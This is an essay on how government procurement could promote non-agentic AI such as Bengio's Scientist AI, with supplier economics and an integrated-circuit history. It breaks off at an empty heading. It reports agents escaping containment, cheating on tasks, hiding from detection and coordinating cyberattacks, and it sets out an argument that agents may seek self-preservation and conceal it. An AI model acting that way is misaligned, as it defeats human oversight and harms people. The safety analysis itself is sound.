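# Government procurement as a lever for non-agentic AI

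## Non-agentic AI and the ways a government can buy

Non-agentic AI explains, predicts or answers questions without pursuing goals of its own by acting on the world. An AI agent does pursue goals. If a user tells it to repair a program, it reads the files, rewrites the code, runs the tests and tries again, with little human direction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the leading AI companies' focus on agents is dangerous, and they propose a non-agentic design called Scientist AI as a safer alternative. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, now develops the design.

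Companies have little commercial reason to follow him while their customers pay for agents. But governments are customers too. OECD's *AI in public procurement* puts public procurement, which is what public bodies buy from outside suppliers, at about 13% of GDP in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and public buyers routinely attach conditions unrelated to price. Whether they could bring non-agentic AI to market by asking for it depends on exactly what they ask for and which ways of buying are open to them.

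### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have none. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one state of the world over another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

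Goal-directedness is probably the hardest of these to detect from outside. On their account, a classifier that has learned only to match its probabilities to the data has no preference about which answer it gives. If its designer gives one kind of answer double weight, it acquires a preference. A language model that has learned only to continue human text likewise has no goal, but it typically acquires one when developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers. Even without that further training, the model will act as an agent if a programmer writes a goal into its input and carries out the instructions in its output.

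Bengio and colleagues' case against capable agents starts from the difficulty of writing a goal down. Any instruction leaves gaps, much as any statute leaves loopholes, and a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the instruction will tend to find them. Some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, learning about one's surroundings and gaining control over them, also help with almost any goal. A capable agent could therefore drift toward self-preservation without malice and without being asked to, and it would do best to hide this for as long as its operators could still switch it off. The argument depends on all three ingredients being present at once, so Bengio and colleagues hold that removing any one of them would remove most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities, so that one restraint still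 holds if the other fails.

By September 2026, there had been incidents relevant to this argument. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had specified. He attributes this behavior to training. Developers first train a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, then reward it, by trial and error, for finishing tasks and pleasing raters. The resulting model behaves as if it were still being rewarded. (Bengio uses "seeking" and "trying" as shorthand for what training makes likely, without implying consciousness.) He offers this as a hypothesis. The incidents are consistent with it, but also with a simpler explanation, that developers gave powerful tools to poorly contained agents. The difference matters to a buyer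 because the simpler explanation is a reason to require better containment, while Bengio's is a reason to choose a different kind of system.

An old objection to distinguishing non-agentic from agentic AI is that a system that only answers questions still changes the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Publishing an election forecast can change the result, and if several forecasts would each come true once published, a system free to choose among them could influence the outcome. They propose asking instead for the probability in a hypothetical world where the answer has no effect on events. A second difficulty is more awkward for procurement. A user can turn a good answering system into an agent by asking it what an agent would do next, doing that, feeding back the result and asking again. "Non-agentic" therefore has to describe the model together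 with the software around it. If a contract covered only the model, the buyer or its next contractor would be free to use it to build an agent.

### Scientist AI and its three uses

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates candidate theories, stated as causes and effects, that would explain the available data, and gives each a weight: more for fitting the data, less for every extra bit of length. A *question-answering system* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and reports how probable Y is, averaging over the theories:

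$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data}) \times P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well, but one puts the chance of serious harm at 90% and the other at 10%. The average is 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way may settle on either theory and report 90% or 10% with full confidence, and a regulator reading the output would have no sign that a rival explanation existed. By explicit uncertainty, the authors mean taking both theories into account, and they count it as a safety feature because people tend to act on confident wrong answers about harm. Nobody can list all possible theories, so in practice a neural network approximates this average, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

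Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the current form of the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their answering system, the Predictor, is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. Any searching or tool use is done by separate code that outsiders can audit.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses. One is as a research tool, where the system would propose theories and choose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, and people would run the experiments and return the data. Bengio and colleagues cite protein-structure prediction as evidence that AI can advance science without being an agent. The example is fair, but it is much narrower than the general scientist they have in mind.

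Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions and can block them. If an agent proposes to delete a set of files, for example, the guardrail estimates the probability that the deletion would violate at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks it if that probability passes a threshold. Of the three uses, this is the easiest to imagine in a government contract because nobody has to give up agents. It may be expensive, however, because the proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

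The remaining use of non-agentic AI is to help researchers build safer advanced AI. They would ask it whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. An untrustworthy agent doing the same job might recommend code with a hidden back door.

Scientist AI is still a research programme, and nobody has one for sale. The 2025 paper reports that the methods for weighing theories had so far worked only in specialised domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out. The 2026 paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but it gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the stage that turns raw text into evidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that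 someone builds on top of the Predictor, and that experiments to test its assumptions have only been proposed. The nearest thing to a product is the short-term plan of 2025, a guardrail that researchers would make by adapting an existing language model and that they describe as not perfectly reliable.

### The buyer's instruments

A purchase condition is a requirement that a product or supplier must meet before a buyer will sign, pay or renew. The most direct way to set one is in the technical specification, which describes what the buyer will accept. A health ministry could specify a system that attaches a probability to every answer and cannot send messages or run code, and it would then reject any bid that fell short.

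A scoring criterion only makes some bids more likely to win. Suppose a ministry awards 60 points for price, 30 for performance in a trial and 10 for stating uncertainty. A supplier whose system doesn't state its uncertainty loses 10 points but can make them up with a lower price. Such criteria are easy to adopt because they exclude nobody, but suppliers can ignore them for the same reason.

Contract clauses bind the winning supplier after the award, as an example from Chile shows. ChileCompra, the state's central purchasing body, worked with the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez to write standard bidding templates for AI and data science projects. The OECD lists transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability among their requirements. The template, the *Formato tipo de bases administrativas*, applies to suppliers who want to sell the state products such as user profiling, fraud detection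 or predictive models. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), two pilot purchases shaped it, one for a model to help the National Health Fund prevent fraud and the other for a system to measure the quality of the legal services that the Public Defender's Office contracts out. Neither job requires an agent. Governments therefore already buy narrow non-agentic AI, but none can yet buy a general non-agentic system with evidence that it has no goals.

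Chile's clauses also call for auditable AI rather than AI without goals. An auditable system has outputs, logs and development records that let an outsider check what it did and why, and an agent with good logs could meet much of that requirement. Other buyers might settle for bounded AI, where the operator limits the system's tasks, permissions and running time in advance, and an agent can meet that requirement too. Romina Garrido, who coordinated the Chilean project at the research group GobLab, told Open Contracting Partnership that buyers should describe their problem rather than fix on a particular solution. That is sound advice for buying a fraud model, but it conflicts with wanting non-agentic AI for its own sake, because "non-agentic" is a property of the solution. A government that wants this would have to explain why it should reject a well-logged agent that catches more fraud.

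A government can make payment depend on a certificate, which leaves the checking to someone else. Certification rests on assurance, the evidence from tests, inspection or proof that a system has the properties its supplier claims. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to the US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets three levels of security for contractors and makes verification mandatory. They think it could inform AI procurement standards, but that buyers would first need safety and reliability measures that apply across AI systems.

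The two remaining instruments suit a product that does not yet exist. Under a research contract, the buyer pays for work and accepts that it may fail. A science ministry could, for example, pay a laboratory to run the experiments that LawZero has proposed. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price if it meets a stated standard. Several governments and the Gates Foundation made one for pneumococcal vaccines.

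### Changing old suppliers or launching new ones

A government that wants non-agentic AI might have either of two easily confused aims. It might want to change what existing developers build, so that a large company adds honest probabilities, limits on action or an independent guardrail to the products it already sells. Or it might want to give a new supplier its first customers, so that a design like Scientist AI moves from research into use.

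Specifications, clauses and certificates put pressure on companies that already have something to sell. If the desired product doesn't exist yet, a strict condition attracts either no bids or old products with new labels. Research contracts and advance commitments can support a newcomer, but they put no pressure on an established company that does not want the money. Some instruments even serve one of these aims, pressuring established companies or supporting new ones, at the expense of the other. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that the cost of complying with defence procurement rules keeps firms out and may weaken competition. Small new firms are presumably the least able to afford that cost.

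Bengio's plan when he launched LawZero leaned toward the newcomer's route. He told reporters he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In that plan, a government looks more like a funder than a buyer. The guardrail could serve both aims, since a public buyer that refused to run agents without an independent guardrail would put pressure on the agents' makers and create demand for whoever built the guardrail.

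### Buying instead of legislating

The main advantage of procurement over legislation on agents is speed. According to Universidad de los Andes, the Chilean template is a set of model clauses that ChileCompra, an executive body, issued by resolution in 2022. An agency that already has authority over its own contracts can act in this way without waiting for a parliament to agree on what an agent is. It also doesn't need a general mandate. A purchase condition applies only to companies that choose to sell to the state, so the agency doesn't have to justify it for every firm in the economy and can try it on one contract first. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that market mechanisms have built-in enforcement, since a supplier that fails the condition loses the sale, and that foreign suppliers who want the business must also comply.

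The same features are also a weakness, because the agency or the next administration can undo a resolution by issuing another. Laws change too, but usually after public debate and a vote. According to the World Privacy Forum, use of the Chilean template was mandatory for only about a year. ChileCompra carried its content into a directive, revised in March 2026, that makes recommendations to public bodies.

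Enforcing a condition through lost sales also works only if the buyer can leave the supplier. The OECD lists skills gaps and vendor lock-in among the obstacles governments face. Lock-in means that a public body depends on one supplier's proprietary technology and data formats. A ministry that cannot tell whether a system pursues goals, or cannot run its services without the current supplier, has little power to enforce its condition.

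The narrow reach of procurement is a more serious objection when the worry is loss of control. A clause requiring a supplier to fix a discriminatory fraud model protects the people whose claims it scores. But an uncontrolled agent could do harm well beyond the customer who bought it, so a government that bought only non-agentic AI would still be exposed to every agent its suppliers sold to others. A supplier can also meet the condition with a separate government version and leave its main product unchanged. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions will not be enough without legislation and international treaties, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. Purchasing could still reduce the wider risk, but only if the condition also applied to the product everyone else buys, or if the new supplier it supported won customers outside government.

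## How much public money reaches AI developers, and when a small buyer matters

Whether a supplier applies a government's condition to the product everyone else buys depends partly on how much it earns from government. For the largest AI developers, the amount seems to be small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, probably gets about 1% of its revenue from public bodies. A buyer with a small share of sales can still change what a supplier builds, depending on the buyer's budget, how many other customers the supplier would lose by complying, and how much it would cost to make a special version for the government.

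### What the US government spends on AI

The most detailed recent count covers the United States. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a report for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description and effective dates between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The previous count, which covered the twenty months before, found $675 million in obligations.

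Obligated money is what an agency has legally committed to pay. Potential value is the most that agencies could pay if they took up every extension and placed every order the contracts allow. Most of the $91.8 billion is in contracts that settle the price of each order separately, so an agency can sign one with a huge maximum value and then order very little. By March 2026, agencies had obligated about 8 cents for each dollar of potential value. Obligated money is therefore the better guide to what suppliers would lose by walking away.

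The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services, a distant second in number of contracts, had $138 million in potential value, and NASA had $45 million. Health and science agencies would probably have the most use for a system that explains data and suggests experiments, but by this count they account for very little of the money.

Searching contract descriptions for two terms gives only the order of magnitude of spending, because it misses AI assistants included in office-software subscriptions and counts the full value of contracts in which AI plays a minor part. Spread over two and a half years, $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, so the federal government's share would be roughly 0.1%. Other governments spend less.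 Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* reports that UK government AI contracts had reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024.

Much of the American money doesn't go to the companies that train the leading models. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. Most of these are integrators, which assemble other companies' products into a working system for an agency. They presumably pass some of the money on to the developers of the models they use, but the contract counts don't show how much.

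A purchase condition would thus often apply to an integrator first. An integrator can meet some conditions without the developer's help, such as keeping logs, restricting what an AI system can access, or putting a guardrail between the model and the agency's files. But it can't remove the goals from a model that another company trained. If the government asked for that, the integrator could only look for a different model.

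### What reaches the developers

In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Financial Express' summary of the company's filing. The full $200 million would have been more than half of its 2024 revenue but about 4% of its 2025 revenue. By 31 October 2026 Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The full award is about 0.25% of that.

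A run rate overstates what a company growing this fast has earned over the year. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or about $44 billion a year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The award is about 0.45% of that annual figure. By either measure, a government that wanted Anthropic to build something different had far more influence in 2024 than it has now. For OpenAI, Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, gives 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, taken from press reports of audited accounts. The $200 million ceiling would be about 1.5% of that, and a smaller share of OpenAI's 2026 revenue.

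These percentages compare the ceiling of one contract with total revenue, so they don't show the developers' government share, which nobody outside the companies seems to know. The Congressional Research Service found only one government contract with Anthropic on the federal spending website, a State Department award of $18,960, and said it was unclear what percentage of the company's enterprise customers were federal agencies or contractors. The later prospectus helps a little. Financial Express quotes Anthropic as saying that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together accounted for about 25%. But 48% of revenue in those months came through cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, and an agency that uses Claude through its Amazon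 or Google account may not be visible as a government customer.

The best available figure comes from Anthropic executives, in court filings. The company sued in March 2026 to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* reports from the filings that Anthropic had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and that more than $150 million was tied to existing and expected defence contracts. The $500 million is about 0.6% of the October run rate and a little over 1% of the nine-month pace. A company suing over lost business has a reason to overstate it, and the forecast predates most of the year's growth, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. For comparison, Anthropic's five largest customers must have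 averaged about $1.7 billion each over nine months.

### Refuse, build a separate version, or change everything

Suppose a government will buy a developer's product only if it meets some condition. Let *G* be what the developer would earn from the government each year by meeting it, and *C* what it earns from everyone else. Some of those other customers may dislike the condition, so let *d* be the share of *C* that the developer would lose if it applied the condition to its whole product. Finally, let *F* be the yearly cost of a separate government version. The developer can refuse, build the separate version, or change everything, and it ends up with:

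$$\text{Refuse: } C \qquad\quad \text{Separate version: } C + G - F \qquad\quad \text{Change everything: } C(1-d) + G$$

Changing everything beats refusing when the lost private sales, *dC*, are smaller than *G*. It beats a separate version when *dC* is smaller than *F*. The developer changes its whole product only when both hold:

$$dC < G \quad \text{and} \quad dC < F$$

With *C* at $81 billion and *G* at $0.2 billion, Anthropic does better to accept the condition only if *d*, the share of customers (weighted by spending) who would leave because of it, is under about 0.25%. The limit rises to 0.6% with the company's own figure of $0.5 billion for *G*. Even if one company won all of the $2.9 billion a year that the federal government obligates for AI, the limit would be about 3.6%.

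A bigger government budget can't solve this by itself, because *F* also sets a limit. The table shows some cases, all with *C* at $81 billion. The values of *F* and *d* are invented for illustration, and amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| *G* | *F* | *d* | Refuse | Separate version | Change everything | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1% | 81.00 | 80.90 | 80.69 | Refuse |
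| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1% | 81.00 | 81.45 | 80.69 | Separate version |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | 1% | 81.00 | 83.85 | 83.09 | Separate version |
| 2.9 | 1.0 | 1% | 81.00 | 82.90 | 83.09 | Change everything |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 81.00 | 81.45 | 81.46 | Change everything |

The government spends almost six times as much in the third row as in the second and gets the same result. More money can lead a developer that would have refused the condition to build a separate version for the government. Once a separate version is worth its cost, spending more brings no benefit to anyone outside government. The developer then changes its main product only if the condition would lose it very few private customers, or if keeping two versions is expensive.

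This holds even for a company that depends heavily on the state. A supplier that earned as much from government as from everyone else (*G* = *C*) would almost never refuse, but it would still build a separate version whenever *F* was smaller than *dC*.

### What this means for conditions on AI

The size of *d* depends on the condition. Khaleej Times attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for its Claude models, particularly Claude Code, a coding agent. Removing agency from the whole product would remove a capability customers pay for. Nobody has measured the effect, but even a 10% loss would be $8.1 billion a year. That is more than all federal agencies obligated for AI in two and a half years, and more than any plausible *G* could offset.

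Few customers would leave over a requirement to attach honest probabilities to answers, and some might prefer it, in which case *d* is zero or negative. The developer may still not have made the change, either because it didn't think the work worthwhile or because it didn't know that customers wanted it. (The model ignores the one-off cost of doing the work. If that cost is *K*, changing everything beats refusing only when *dC* + *K* is less than *G*.) A modest government order could plausibly persuade the developer to make the change for all its customers. The same goes for better logs.

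*F* depends on how deeply the condition changes the product. A developer can cheaply meet conditions on access or settings in a separate government version. Anthropic already sells variants of one model to different customers. Observer reports that in November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A government version with tools switched off and permissions reduced would be a small addition.

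But switching off the tools would not remove the goals that, on Bengio's account, the model acquired in training. A government that took his view would have to ask for a model trained in another way, which would require a separate training run and raise *F* far above *G*. Since *dC* would also exceed *G*, the developer would refuse. A small buyer can therefore get an established developer to make a government variant under the shallow version of a non-agentic condition, but not under the deep version, which matters more for loss of control.

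A buyer could try to rule out a separate government version by dealing only with companies whose main product meets the condition. The developer would then have to refuse or change its main product, and *F* would no longer affect its decision. This could work well if the condition costs little to meet. If the condition is expensive, a developer that would have supplied a government version would instead supply nothing.

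Time matters too, because a company may be unable to separate its customers at short notice. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic couldn't turn down this legal order as it could a purchase condition, but the case shows a rule about some users changing the product for all of them because *F* was temporarily prohibitive. With a few months' notice, the company could presumably have built a filter.

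### A supplier with no other customers

A new supplier has no private customers to lose, so *C* is zero and *d* doesn't matter. *F* becomes the full cost of building the product, and the supplier goes ahead if *G* exceeds *F*. A government whose orders would be trivial to Anthropic could therefore determine whether a new supplier builds the product.

The difficulty is the size of *F*. Khaleej Times puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $9 billion between January and June 2026, more than federal agencies obligated across all 1,743 AI contracts. The comparison overstates the cost of a single new system, because much of Anthropic's computing serves existing customers. Even so, ordinary agency purchases could hardly pay for a general Scientist AI trained at the scale of the leading models, though they might pay for a guardrail adapted from an existing model or a system that covers one scientific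 field.

Some features of federal contracting would help a newcomer. Denford and colleagues found that about 34% of the contracts were set aside for small businesses, and that 87% of the firms held only one or two contracts, though a few large firms held much of the value. They also found that some contracts were cost-based, meaning that the government pays the supplier's expenses and sometimes a fee. The government then bears *F*, and the supplier doesn't have to rely on later sales to recover it. Many other contracts went to a single firm without competition, which Denford and colleagues took as a sign that agencies thought only that firm could do the work. A developer with an unusual design could make that argument if an agency wanted the design.

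If the new supplier succeeds, *C* will no longer be zero. Private customers may start asking the supplier for agents, and it will face the same calculation as Anthropic. A government that launched a non-agentic supplier would have to think about what will keep it non-agentic once the government is a minor customer.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a developer that refuses loses only *G*, but private customers may react as well. If the developer also loses a share *s* of its other revenue by refusing, changing everything beats refusing when *dC* is less than *G* + *sC*. With *C* at $81 billion, each percentage point of *s* adds $810 million to the cost of refusing, more than Anthropic's expected public-sector revenue.

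The blacklisting dispute offers some evidence about *s*. Business Standard reports Anthropic's claims that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon, and that its total loss in 2026 could be multiple billions of dollars. Anthropic also said that the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million, that one customer had paused a $15 million contract, and that another had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the situation with the Pentagon. More than 100 enterprise customers had written with concerns. These are a plaintiff's estimates, and the total was a forecast. Anthropic's run rate still more than doubled between February and April, so any loss of private sales at most slowed very fast growth.

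Refusing a government can also win customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart the day after the president ordered agencies to stop using it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later prospectus still warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. Prospectuses list almost any conceivable risk, so this warning is weak evidence about the size of *s*.

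Neither kind of spillover affects the comparison between changing everything and building a separate version, unless it comes from customers who must meet the condition themselves. A developer that fears the consequences of refusing will build the government version more readily, but its other customers will go on buying the old one. If defence contractors had to use AI that met the Pentagon's condition for all their work, their spending would in effect be added to *G*, and the compliant version would gain a private market.

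Expected growth can raise or lower a government's leverage. Anthropic's executives told the court that public-sector recurring revenue had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and that they had projected multiple billions of dollars over the next five years. A developer with that forecast would concede more to win a government contract than this year's payments suggest. But *C* was growing as well. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone, twenty times the public-sector revenue it had expected for the year.

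Competition may be the most important omission. The share *d* depends on what other developers do, because customers can leave only if they have somewhere to go. If every leading developer met the condition at once, few customers would leave, and each developer could change its main product at little cost. If one held out, it would gain customers from the rest. A government could lower *d* by setting the same condition for all its suppliers, but it would need all of them to accept. Having several suppliers at least lets it do without one of them. By May 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

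The model also counts revenue where a company would count profit. Losing a customer saves the cost of the computing power used to serve them. If a developer keeps 50 cents of each dollar of revenue after that cost, losing $100 million in sales hurts it as much as spending $50 million on a separate version. Changing everything therefore looks better than it does in the table, but only by a factor of about two. It still wouldn't make sense for a condition that would drive away a tenth of the customers.

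### Free tools and standard licences

The government often doesn't pay a normal price or negotiate over what it gets, although the model so far assumes it does both. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave agencies access to their AI tools for a nominal $1. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argues that the government becomes dependent on the companies as agencies build the tools into their work and the companies gain access to government data, and that it ends up relying on them if something goes wrong. Edwards, a researcher at Georgetown Law, wrote this in the month of the announcement, so it was a prediction.

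In the model, *G* has fallen to $1, so threatening to withhold it gives the government no leverage. The government can still bargain, because a company that charges $1 is evidently after something else, such as later contracts, a reputation as a trusted supplier, or habits that will be hard to break. The government could ask for something in return for granting access, but it would have to do so at the start, because each month of use makes leaving harder and the threat to leave less believable.

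Lower levels of government often buy AI without negotiating. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves. Many purchases never went to tender because they fell below the price at which local rules require one. An employee could buy a cheap subscription with a city payment card, or use a free service such as ChatGPT, without telling anyone. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In such cases the cities accepted the supplier's terms unchanged.

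A procurement director told the researchers that price thresholds sort risk by dollar value so that staff can spend their time on the largest projects. This works for office furniture but badly for AI, where even a free transcription tool can pass residents' information to its maker, as one official recalled. The problem is worse when the goal is to buy non-agentic AI, because an agent can be cheap and still have broad permissions, and a condition that applies only above a price threshold would miss such an agent.

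The sample was small and leaned toward large cities because the researchers found the cities partly through their own contacts. Open Contracting Partnership reached similar conclusions after speaking to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It found that public bodies mostly bought off-the-shelf licences for tasks such as writing and document management, often through cloud or office software they already had. They also got AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in existing tools.

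A standard licence weakens the buyer because the supplier makes one product and the buyer decides only how many employees get an account. A city that spends $100,000 a year on Claude would be one of more than 11,900 customers spending at least that much. In the model's terms, its *G* is far smaller than the cost of a separate version or any loss of private sales that the supplier would notice. Unless the condition costs the supplier almost nothing, the city has to take the product as it is or go without.

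### Buying together

Public bodies too small to influence a supplier alone can partly overcome this by pooling their purchases. Suppose a separate non-agentic version costs the supplier $20 million a year, and each of a hundred cities spends $1 million. One city's spending wouldn't justify the separate version, but together the cities would spend $100 million, and the supplier would gain $80 million by making it. The Open Contracting Partnership sees a clear shift toward pooling, with central technology agencies negotiating for all government departments.

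Central buying helps with small purchases as well. One of the cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues ran its AI review inside a central purchasing system, and an employee there was fairly confident that it would catch any AI system the city acquired. Three cities had set up AI reviews, which could cover free tools that the purchasing department never saw. Other cities learned of purchases only afterwards. Some cities copied questions and contract clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments. That saves each city from working out what to ask. It doesn't give any of them more to spend, but a supplier that finds the same clause in fifty contracts may find it simpler to comply everywhere.

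Copying can also work against the buyer. Many cities "piggyback", or adopt a contract that another government has already signed. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did this without renegotiating, so weak terms spread as easily as strong ones.

Pooling has the same limit as any other increase in *G*. The hundred cities get a separate version, and the supplier's other customers still get the ordinary product. To change that, the cities would have to choose a condition that other customers don't mind or that is awkward to meet in a separate version.

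Central buying also carries a political risk. Open Contracting Partnership points out that it puts decisions in fewer hands, while individual agencies still decide how they use what the centre has bought. When the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its government-wide purchasing schedule in 2026, it closed that route for every agency that relied on it, until a court intervened. An office with that much power could require suppliers to limit what their agents do, but under a different administration it could require them to remove those limits.

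## Integrated circuits for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo computer

Governments are minor customers of the largest AI developers, but in the early 1960s the US government was almost the only customer for integrated circuits. In 1962 it bought every one that American companies shipped. Two purchases, for the Minuteman nuclear missile and for the Apollo computer that guided astronauts to the Moon, moved the circuits into large-scale production, and within five years most sales were going to private buyers. This is the standard example of a government changing a technology by buying it, so it matters which features of the case a buyer of non-agentic AI could reproduce.

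### A product few others wanted

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors, resistors and the connections between them in one piece of silicon. Engineers had previously wired these parts together one by one, and any joint could fail. By 1960 the separate parts were quite reliable, but systems contained so many of them that failure rates were still too high (Slomovic, 1988, *Anteing Up*). The problem was worst in military equipment. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command report from about 1965, reports that the number of active electronic components grew twelvefold between the B-17 bomber and the later B-58.

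Commercial buyers had less to gain from integrated circuits, because an office computer could be bulky and a technician could repair it when it failed. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, but it decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. The circuits were also very expensive at first. According to EEJournal, the US Navy authorised an order for 64 simple circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. The company built them by hand and didn't deliver them until late 1962.

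### What the Air Force and NASA bought

In 1962 the Air Force wanted its Minuteman missile to fly farther without carrying less or becoming less reliable. New engines would have required costly development, so Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that worked on the missile's guidance, proposed making the electronics smaller and lighter instead. It had three ways to do this and chose integrated circuits, which were just emerging. That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits, according to the Computer History Museum, though another of the museum's pages lists 22.

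Early in the Minuteman programme, Autonetics asked parts makers for about 100 times the reliability they then achieved, according to Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program*, an old article that the magazine put online in 2000. The orders were also large. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reports that a division of North American Aviation had ordered $16 million of integrated circuits, equal to about a fifth of the industry's shipments that year.

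The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the Apollo guidance computer, and the defence contractor Raytheon built it. An early version without integrated circuits filled six refrigerator-size cabinets, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. The later flight model weighed 58 pounds and took up one cubic foot.

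The designers built all the computer's logic from one standard circuit, a three-input NOR gate. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0, and engineers can build any logical operation by connecting enough of them. The only other integrated circuit in the machine amplified signals from the memory. The Computer History Museum's *1962*, a page on the first uses of chips in computers, says each Apollo computer used about 4,000 gates and the project consumed 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each.

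Eldon Hall, who led the hardware design, gave the reasons in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (1965). The gate was the only circuit that makers could supply in large quantities when the laboratory made its choice. It was simple enough for several companies to make interchangeable versions, which kept them in competition. Buying one part in bulk also gave the laboratory enough data to prove its reliability quickly. In exchange, the computer needed a few more gates and was perhaps less resistant to electrical noise.

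The laboratory first tested each maker's gates and told the makers why any had failed, so that they could correct their processes. Companies that did well enough went on a list of approved suppliers. Every lot of gates for flight computers then went through visual inspection, temperature cycling, a centrifuge and 168 hours of operation, with electrical tests along the way. Engineers took the failed gates apart and accepted or rejected the whole lot according to how many had failed and why, because some defects could escape every test and cause trouble months later.

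Hall's data up to October 1964 show large differences between makers. The last column below assumes a computer with 4,000 gates and uses his failure rates, which are upper estimates at 90% confidence.

| Maker | Failed in first trials | Failed in screening | Failures in use per 1,000 hours | Average time between gate failures in one computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1.8% | 0.005% | 5,000 hours |
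| B | 26% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| C | 58% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 14 hours |

A trip to the Moon and back took about 200 hours, so a computer built from C's gates would probably have failed on the way. By September 1965 maker A's estimated rate had fallen to 0.0015%, or one gate failure in about 16,700 hours. Steady orders seem to have mattered too. The laboratory bought no gates between June and October 1964, and the supplier stopped the production line. After it restarted, several lots had more failures, until rapid feedback from customers reduced them again.

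### The private market catches up

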